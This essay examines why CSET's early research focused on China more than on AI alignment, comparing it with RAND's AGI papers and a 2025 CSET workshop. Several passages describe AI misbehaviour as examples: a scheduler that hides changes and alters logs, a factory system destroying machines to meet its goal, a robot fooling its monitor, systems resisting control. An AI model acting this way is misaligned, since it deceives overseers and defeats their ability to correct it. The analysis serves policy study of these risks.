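Danzig accepted that the military had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argued that complex and opaque technologies will produce accidents, unexpected interactions and openings for sabotage. Deterrence can't prevent machines from failing, because it works by discouraging enemies from attacking. Success makes the problem worse, since other countries copy the leader's technology and may operate it with lower safety standards. He also doubted that keeping a person in charge of each decision would help much when that person depends on machines for information and has little time. He recommended that the United States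 plan for accidents with its allies and its opponents.

He used "loss of control" more broadly than alignment researchers usually do. The term covered an escaped pathogen or two automated systems that provoke each other, as well as a maintenance scheduler that hides its own changes. He saw the danger because of his career, and he drew much of his evidence from nuclear weapons and aviation, fields in which the military has decades of experience with accidents. Open Philanthropy liked the argument enough to pay for outreach about the report.

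Matheny is harder to classify. He worked for years in global health, contributed to a World Bank publication on disease control, and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that promotes meat grown from animal cells. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He then joined IARPA and later became its director. The table of founders lists him under intelligence, but his interest in catastrophic risk came first, so his time at IARPA is a poor guide to his priorities.

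Yet he ran CSET while it established its work on talent, chips and China, and his director of strategy, Toner, came from AI safety. If staff concerns alone had decided the agenda, a center with these two near the top should have produced more on alignment. Official demand, or a deliberate plan to earn officials' trust, therefore seems to explain its early work on China better than its leaders' backgrounds do.

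Less senior analysts could also change subjects. According to CSET, Zachary Arnold, who had studied visa rules, later wrote with Toner about the AI community's divisions over AI risk.

### "AGI-pilled" and the plan to hire

In 2025, Schneider asked Toner whether CSET should start studying forecasts that AI would change the world within a couple of years. She answered that she was part of both the AI safety community, where people took such forecasts seriously, and CSET, where most of her team was not "AGI-pilled". CSET had done a lot of work on scaling (how AI improves with more computing power and data) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), but not what she called the "OMG AGI" work.

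She said CSET was hiring someone to work on frontier AI and that she hoped to do more on it. She preferred the term "frontier AI" because people disagreed about what "AGI" meant. She ruled out a report predicting AGI in 2027, but thought it important to consider that AGI might arrive soon enough to matter for policy.

Toner's remark shows that most of the staff did not share the worldview of CSET's original donor, but not that careers in defense or China studies were the reason. Plenty of machine learning researchers also doubted that AGI was close, and those convinced it was may have preferred to work at AI companies or safety organizations. Toner thought AI might stay "jagged", very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would make a sudden leap less likely. She also told CSET that its researchers are free to disagree, because the center has no house view.

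The new position is a poor test of whether staffing shapes the work, because officials' questions have also changed. Congress told the Pentagon in December 2025 to prepare for AGI, and Toner's media appearances in 2026 ranged from Chinese copying of American models to AI systems that cause harm despite their safeguards. If CSET now publishes more on loss of control, it will be hard to tell whether the new specialist or the new demand was responsible.

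## Whether alignment research was displaced, recast or not yet feasible

If research on China displaced research on alignment, CSET, CSIS and CNAS should have published many studies of China and few of alignment. They don't appear to publish totals by topic, and nobody else seems to have counted. Even if a count showed this pattern, it would not explain the cause. CSET's staff may have had no time for alignment because officials wanted other work, they may have studied it under names that officials found easier to accept, or there may have been too little to study until AI systems became more capable.

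### A small sample from 2020

CSET lists its publications by date, so even a small sample gives a rough idea of what it was publishing at the time. The sample here is ten consecutive entries in *Reports* from about April and May 2020, and ten more listed for October and November. An entry counts as about China if its title or description makes China the main subject, and as about AI safety if it mainly concerns AI systems that fail or do things their developers didn't intend.

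By this rule, 11 of the 20 entries are about China, though one of them, on export controls for chipmaking equipment, is borderline. None are about AI safety. Of the other nine, four are about American AI hubs or foreign graduates, founders and students, and two are about cyber operations. The last three cover the breakup of large technology companies, AI professionals' views of Pentagon work, and forecasting.

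The figure for China overstates how one-sided CSET's work was. Five of the 11 China entries are translations of Chinese documents, including a scholarship agreement and a speech by Xi Jinping. A translation usually takes much less time than a study. Without the translations, six of the remaining 15 entries (40%) are about China.

The count of zero for safety is also a little misleading, because CSET published its main early safety papers in 2021, and a full count for 2019 to 2022 would include them. Still, a reader of CSET's 2020 publications would have learned a lot about China and very little about whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

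### CSET's advice to NIST

On May 31, 2019, a week before Toner testified to the US-China commission, CSET answered NIST's request for advice on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. The phrase came from one of President Trump's executive orders.

CSET (2019) defined a trustworthy system as one that consistently works as intended across the uses its makers prescribe. A system might fail to meet this standard because someone attacks it, because conditions in use differ from those in training, or because it has "misspecified goals". Misspecified goals are a central problem in alignment, and they are why the maintenance scheduler postpones inspections. CSET cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and other researchers, and a list of AI systems that had met their stated goals in ways nobody wanted.

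CSET argued that standards should come only after a long process of learning how AI systems fail, how to measure the likelihood of failure, and how to check a system in the laboratory before anyone relies on it. The national test bed was meant to make this research possible by giving academic, commercial and government researchers a digital platform with data, code and environments for testing their systems. Companies could also use it to let researchers examine a model that seemed too risky to publish. CSET's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had declined to release in full that year.

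CSET argued for the test bed mainly on safety grounds. It also listed several other benefits, including that the test bed would make American AI more competitive by giving researchers access to more data and code.

Within about a week, CSET answered one official request about safety and another about China. The NIST response fits the idea that CSET worked on what officials asked about, but not the idea that officials asked only about China. It also shows that CSET could write competently about misspecified goals before it had found a full-time machine learning specialist.

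Six days after CSET responded to NIST, three groups closer to alignment research sent a joint response (Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, 2019). When NIST published a draft plan, CSET again asked for a test bed and urged NIST to call on other agencies to fund basic research on trustworthiness. In 2021, CSET answered NIST's questions about a framework for managing AI risk.

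Having an official audience didn't guarantee results. Two years after its first request, CSET was still asking Congress to fund the test bed.

### How alignment became "specification"

In 2021, CSET began a series of briefs called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. In the first, it divided the field into robustness, assurance and specification. A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance, in this series, means that people can analyze and understand the system. Specification means making the system's behavior match its designer's intentions, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. Later briefs covered adversarial attacks, interpretability, specification, and ways for a system to report how uncertain it is.

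That July, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) used the same three categories to explain to policymakers how AI might cause disasters. It included short fictional scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. In one, the managers of a chip factory tell an AI system to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. The system prevents outages by overheating and destroying the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, which leaves no chips to package, so the line never starts.

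This is a good explanation of an alignment failure for someone who has never heard the term. The system does what the managers asked but undermines almost everything they wanted, without being broken or attacked. Four months earlier, the NSCAI commissioners had left this kind of failure out of their summary of their chapter on "justified confidence".

Arnold and Toner also listed competition as a danger, writing that companies, militaries and governments that fear falling behind are more likely to use faulty systems or cut corners on testing. They compared this to Boeing's rush to develop the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Open Philanthropy had cited much the same concern as a reason for founding CSET. Arnold and Toner also suggested that accident prevention could offer a chance to work with China, which faces the same risks.

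They also recommended that companies share information about accidents and near misses, as airlines do, and that the government spend more on safety research. Federal agencies and companies were spending billions on AI research every year, they wrote, but almost none of it on safety.

Arnold and Toner covered loss of control in much less depth. They wrote that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or because it had learned to do so in training. The scenario that follows illustrates resistance by design. A wiring fault makes an aircraft bank sharply, and the autopilot softens the pilots' corrections because its engineers built it to smooth out sudden movements. No scenario shows a system that has learned to resist.

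That omission affects how much one can trust a test. Arnold and Toner hoped that testing would catch most systems that follow the letter of their instructions but not the intent, though they expected some rare failures to get through. They assumed that a system behaves in tests roughly as it will in use, but a maintenance scheduler that alters the officers' logs might pass every test. They knew of the problem, since they mentioned a laboratory robot that had learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it had done its task, but they didn't say what it would mean for the testing they recommended.

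The recasting therefore kept the idea that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal, but mostly dropped the idea that it might work against the people trying to correct it. It also made the problem look more like aviation safety, where engineers learn from crashes. That comparison is less helpful if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to make corrections.

### Who chose the new terms

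The three categories came from alignment research, although CSET may have chosen words such as "accidents" and "reliability" partly to please officials. Arnold and Toner credited the categories to a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. CSET had cited the same article in its advice to NIST.

Toner also has her own objection to the word "alignment". In September 2025, she told Wiblin that it wrongly implies a single, clear objective for AI systems to align with. She preferred "steerability", meaning whether people can reliably direct a system to behave as they intend. The distinction is reasonable, since a perfectly steerable system could still do terrible things for whoever steers it. Her objection is also about accuracy, and she could have made it to an audience of alignment researchers.

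The terms helped the work reach people in defense. CSET's *Algorithmic Warfare* records that the trade magazine National Defense interviewed Toner about *AI Accidents*. One interview is slight evidence of influence, but a paper on the theory of misaligned goals might not have led to one.

### Grants to outside researchers

By mid-2023, CSET had also begun paying for technical research through a new program, Foundational Research Grants. The program funds outside teams, whereas in-house fellows and analysts do most of CSET's work. CSET's *Call for research ideas* offered up to $750,000 per project for research on the assurance of general-purpose AI systems. It used "assurance" broadly, to mean producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

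In the call, CSET explained that existing methods were inadequate because engineers had designed them for ordinary software, or for autonomous systems that carry out a specific task in a specific environment. A chatbot or coding assistant can face almost any request, so nobody can list in advance the conditions it needs to handle. CSET wanted to know, for example, whether efforts to understand the inner workings of AI models would remain useful as the models grew. Another project might examine whether flaws such as invented facts were temporary problems or basic weaknesses of the technology. CSET was less interested in projects that would only improve a score on an existing safety test.

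The policy question behind these technical ones was whether there was a clear path to using such systems where lives are at stake, or whether policymakers should assume that this would be unwise for the foreseeable future. CSET went further than the NSCAI here, because a researcher with a CSET grant could conclude that the government shouldn't use a system at all.

CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* names nine grantees. The grant closest to alignment went to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, for measuring and reducing deception by AI systems. Other grantees have studied how to audit advanced models, monitor AI agents after release, and decide which risks from frontier AI would be intolerable. None of the nine descriptions mentions China. CSET is also asking for research on the risks of AI models that companies use internally before releasing them. *Foundational Research Grants* gives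 no amounts or dates for individual grants, so readers can't compare this spending with CSET's spending on China.

The grants got around a shortage of technical staff. They also depended on Toner, who directed the program. She co-wrote *AI Accidents* and the brief on specification, and in 2022 she and Ashwin Acharya mapped research papers on AI safety. She later helped lead CSET's workshop on automated AI research.

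Toner, who came from the AI safety community, seems to have contributed to nearly all of CSET's major safety work. This supports the claim that staff backgrounds matter, though mainly by showing what happens when a center employs someone with that background. If CSET had hired three or four such people in 2019, it would probably have published more on alignment, regardless of what officials were asking.

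### Whether official questions crowded out alignment

Alignment research was displaced only if someone at CSET worked on a question from officials when they could have worked on alignment. The 2020 sample contains a small possible example. In October, Zachary Arnold helped write a study of immigrant founders, and he and Matheny sent the Department of Homeland Security a comment on student visas. Either man could have spent that time on AI safety, since Matheny had once written about human extinction and Arnold would co-write *AI Accidents* the following year.

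However, nothing suggests that they wanted to. A better example of displacement would be an alignment project that a CSET researcher proposed and then dropped because no official was interested. No such project has come to light, but this is only modest evidence against displacement, because people rarely publish accounts of papers they didn't write.

Analysts who wanted to influence policy had an incentive to write about China. Toner told Wiblin that "China bad" had been one of the few things people in American policy could agree on, so proposals that would hurt China could win support even when their goals were unclear.

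CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy, doesn't seem to have minded the result. In 2021, CSET described its larger grant agreement as a vote of confidence from the foundation in both its work and its policy outcomes. This is only CSET's account, but Open Philanthropy cared about alignment and could have asked for more work on it if it had thought that CSET was neglecting its purpose.

Open Philanthropy was also funding alignment research elsewhere. One grant, which it listed alongside those to CSET, gave about $710,000 to extend MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy later joined the National Science Foundation and Good Ventures, a related foundation, in a program on the safety of AI systems that learn, under which NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. If Open Philanthropy wanted laboratories to do the technical work and CSET to advise officials, CSET's neglect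 of alignment was a division of labor and might not have reduced the total amount of alignment research.

In November 2019, another donor, the Hewlett Foundation, gave CSET $2 million over two years for a program on AI and cybersecurity. According to the foundation's *Georgetown University*, the money was to create a team that would begin with four subjects, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Both cyber entries in the 2020 sample came out during the grant period, though the list doesn't show who paid for them. A donor who wanted an alignment team at CSET could presumably have funded one in the same way, though CSET would still have had to find people to staff it.

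### Whether it was too early

Toner's own explanation is mainly about timing. She told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the gap between systems people could test and hypothetical ones had only recently narrowed. In a question-and-answer piece published by CSET the same year, she said analysts had previously had to choose between studying concrete questions about fairly basic systems and speculating in the abstract about advanced ones. Now, she said, they could often do concrete work on fairly advanced systems that already existed or could soon be built.

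In 2019, a researcher who wanted to know whether an AI system would deceive its developers had no system that could do so in any interesting way. Open Philanthropy had listed this difficulty among its reservations about the founding grant.

But her explanation can explain why CSET didn't test advanced systems for hidden goals, but not why it didn't publish more about the research that already existed. There was enough of that research to map, and *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) did so. One of its three areas was reward learning, in which a system tries to work out what people want instead of following a goal they wrote down in advance. CSET could have written that paper earlier, or several more like it. Recommending more federal money for safety research, as Arnold and Toner did in 2021, didn't require an advanced AI system either.

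If the lack of capable systems had been the main obstacle, CSET should have started work on advanced AI soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The grants did begin the following year, but in-house work came more slowly, and CSET was still looking for a frontier AI specialist in 2025. The technology can't account for all of that delay. Some of it probably came from a shortage of suitable people, who could earn far more at AI companies, and some from the interests of CSET's existing staff.

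Even Toner, the person most responsible for CSET's safety work, doubted that policy research should always put alignment first. She told ChinaTalk that people who expect AI to automate everything focus on "abstract problems like alignment" and overlook the practical details of how people and machines will work together. If AI's abilities stayed uneven, as she thought likely, those details would matter more.

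### RAND's papers on the race to AGI

RAND is a useful comparison because the Pentagon pays for so much of its work. By 2025 it had a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, though few of its sponsors had commissioned work on the subject, which suggests that official demand was not the only influence on its research.

That September, the initiative and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of papers they had commissioned. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considered how competition to build AGI, particularly between the United States and China, might affect the risk of war. RAND said it had started the initiative independently and paid for it from operating income and gifts. The donors included Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of organizations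 that work on AI risk. In 2025, Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $2.5 million for work on emerging technology.

The funding statement shows that gifts helped pay for RAND's research on AGI, which RAND's contribution totals alone could not show. A defense-funded institution can therefore take up AGI without a government order if it has other money. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

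However, Matheny had become RAND's president in 2022, and around the same time the gifts had grown and AI systems had become much more capable. Any one of these changes might have been enough to produce the initiative.

The content is harder to reconcile with a simple account of official demand. No sponsor had ordered the papers, and some of the donors worried about catastrophe, but most of the contributors still wrote about rivalry between states:

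- Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous period would be a long, uncertain one before AGI arrived, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer.
- Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that competition was already making companies cut corners on safety and could lead to catastrophic accidents.
- James Fearon doubted that AGI would let one nuclear power safely attack another, and worried more about small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction.
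- Karl Mueller looked at how to keep countries from attacking one another's AGI projects out of fear.
- Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI.

Only Brundage made accidents a central concern. The editors' introduction has a section on "the problem of control", by which they mean deterring attacks, managing uses of the technology and giving states reasons for restraint. Alignment researchers would normally use the phrase to mean keeping control of the AI system itself. The editors recast the problem further than *AI Accidents* had, because they saw the danger in the countries competing over AI rather than in the AI system.

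The papers still matter, because a war over AGI could kill a great many people even if every AI system did exactly what its developers wanted. But a RAND sponsor who read the whole collection would learn much more about deterrence than about how anyone might keep an AGI under control.

### The workshop on automated AI research

CSET's closed workshop in July 2025 came closer to alignment. For a day and a half, people from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits discussed what would happen as AI systems did more of the research that produces better ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., January 2026) presents the findings.

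Toner and colleagues described two main dangers of automating AI research. As AI systems take over more of the research, people will understand and oversee less of it. If progress also speeds up, companies and governments will have less time to notice problems and respond. Several participants thought, more speculatively, that a system with goals its developers hadn't intended might use automated research to pursue them. Toner and colleagues also quoted a warning from leaders in the field about an irreversible loss of human control that could end in human extinction.

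Some of the automation had already begun. One successful researcher at the workshop said that AI models needed only 30 minutes for well-chosen tasks that would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used its internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

Some participants expected rapid progress toward very advanced systems, while others expected progress to slow much earlier. They also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new evidence might not settle the disagreement. Even so, they broadly agreed that extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it. Toner and colleagues recommended collecting better indicators of automation inside AI companies and gave policymakers options for making companies disclose more.

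They presented the danger to officials as a potential "major strategic surprise", a phrase intelligence analysts have long used for attacks that nobody saw coming. This also recasts the danger, but it loses less than the earlier language of accidents did, because the text goes on to explain misaligned goals and loss of control in plain terms.

CSET held the workshop to bring what it called niche conversations to a wider audience, so it wasn't responding to a request that many officials were already making. Toner's promotion can't explain the workshop either, because she became interim executive director only that September. She was already a senior figure at CSET, though, and could arrange a workshop on a subject she cared about.

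Saif Khan, who also helped organize the workshop or draft the report, had co-written a 2020 CSET paper on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. A specialist in competition with China could evidently also work on loss of control, which makes it harder to argue that people's backgrounds limit them to one question. But the other authors included Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, and several people who had thought about advanced AI for years.

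The table compares CSET's advice to NIST with the two projects from 2025.

| | CSET's advice to NIST, 2019 | RAND's AGI papers, 2025 | CSET's workshop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials ask? | Yes, NIST did | No, RAND began the work itself | No request is known |
| Who did the work? | CSET staff | Mostly scholars of international relations | CSET staff and AI researchers |
| What could they study? | Simple systems and laboratory examples | Much more capable systems | Much more capable systems |
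| Main question | How to tell whether AI works as intended | How a race to AGI affects peace between states | How automated research might weaken human control |

The 2025 projects from RAND and CSET make the most useful comparison. Both groups of researchers worked without a known government request and within a few months of each other, so neither government demand nor the state of the technology explains why RAND's papers are mostly about rivalry and CSET's report is mostly about control. The most obvious difference is that RAND turned largely to scholars of war and deterrence, while CSET brought in people who build AI systems or study their dangers.

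That supports the staffing claim, but RAND had already called its initiative "Geopolitics of AGI" when it commissioned the papers. It may have invited experts on war because it had a question about war. CSET hasn't given up the older subject. According to CSET's *CyberAI*, Andrew Lohn published a report on AI in competition in September 2026, arguing that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. Officials interested in the race have good reason to read it.
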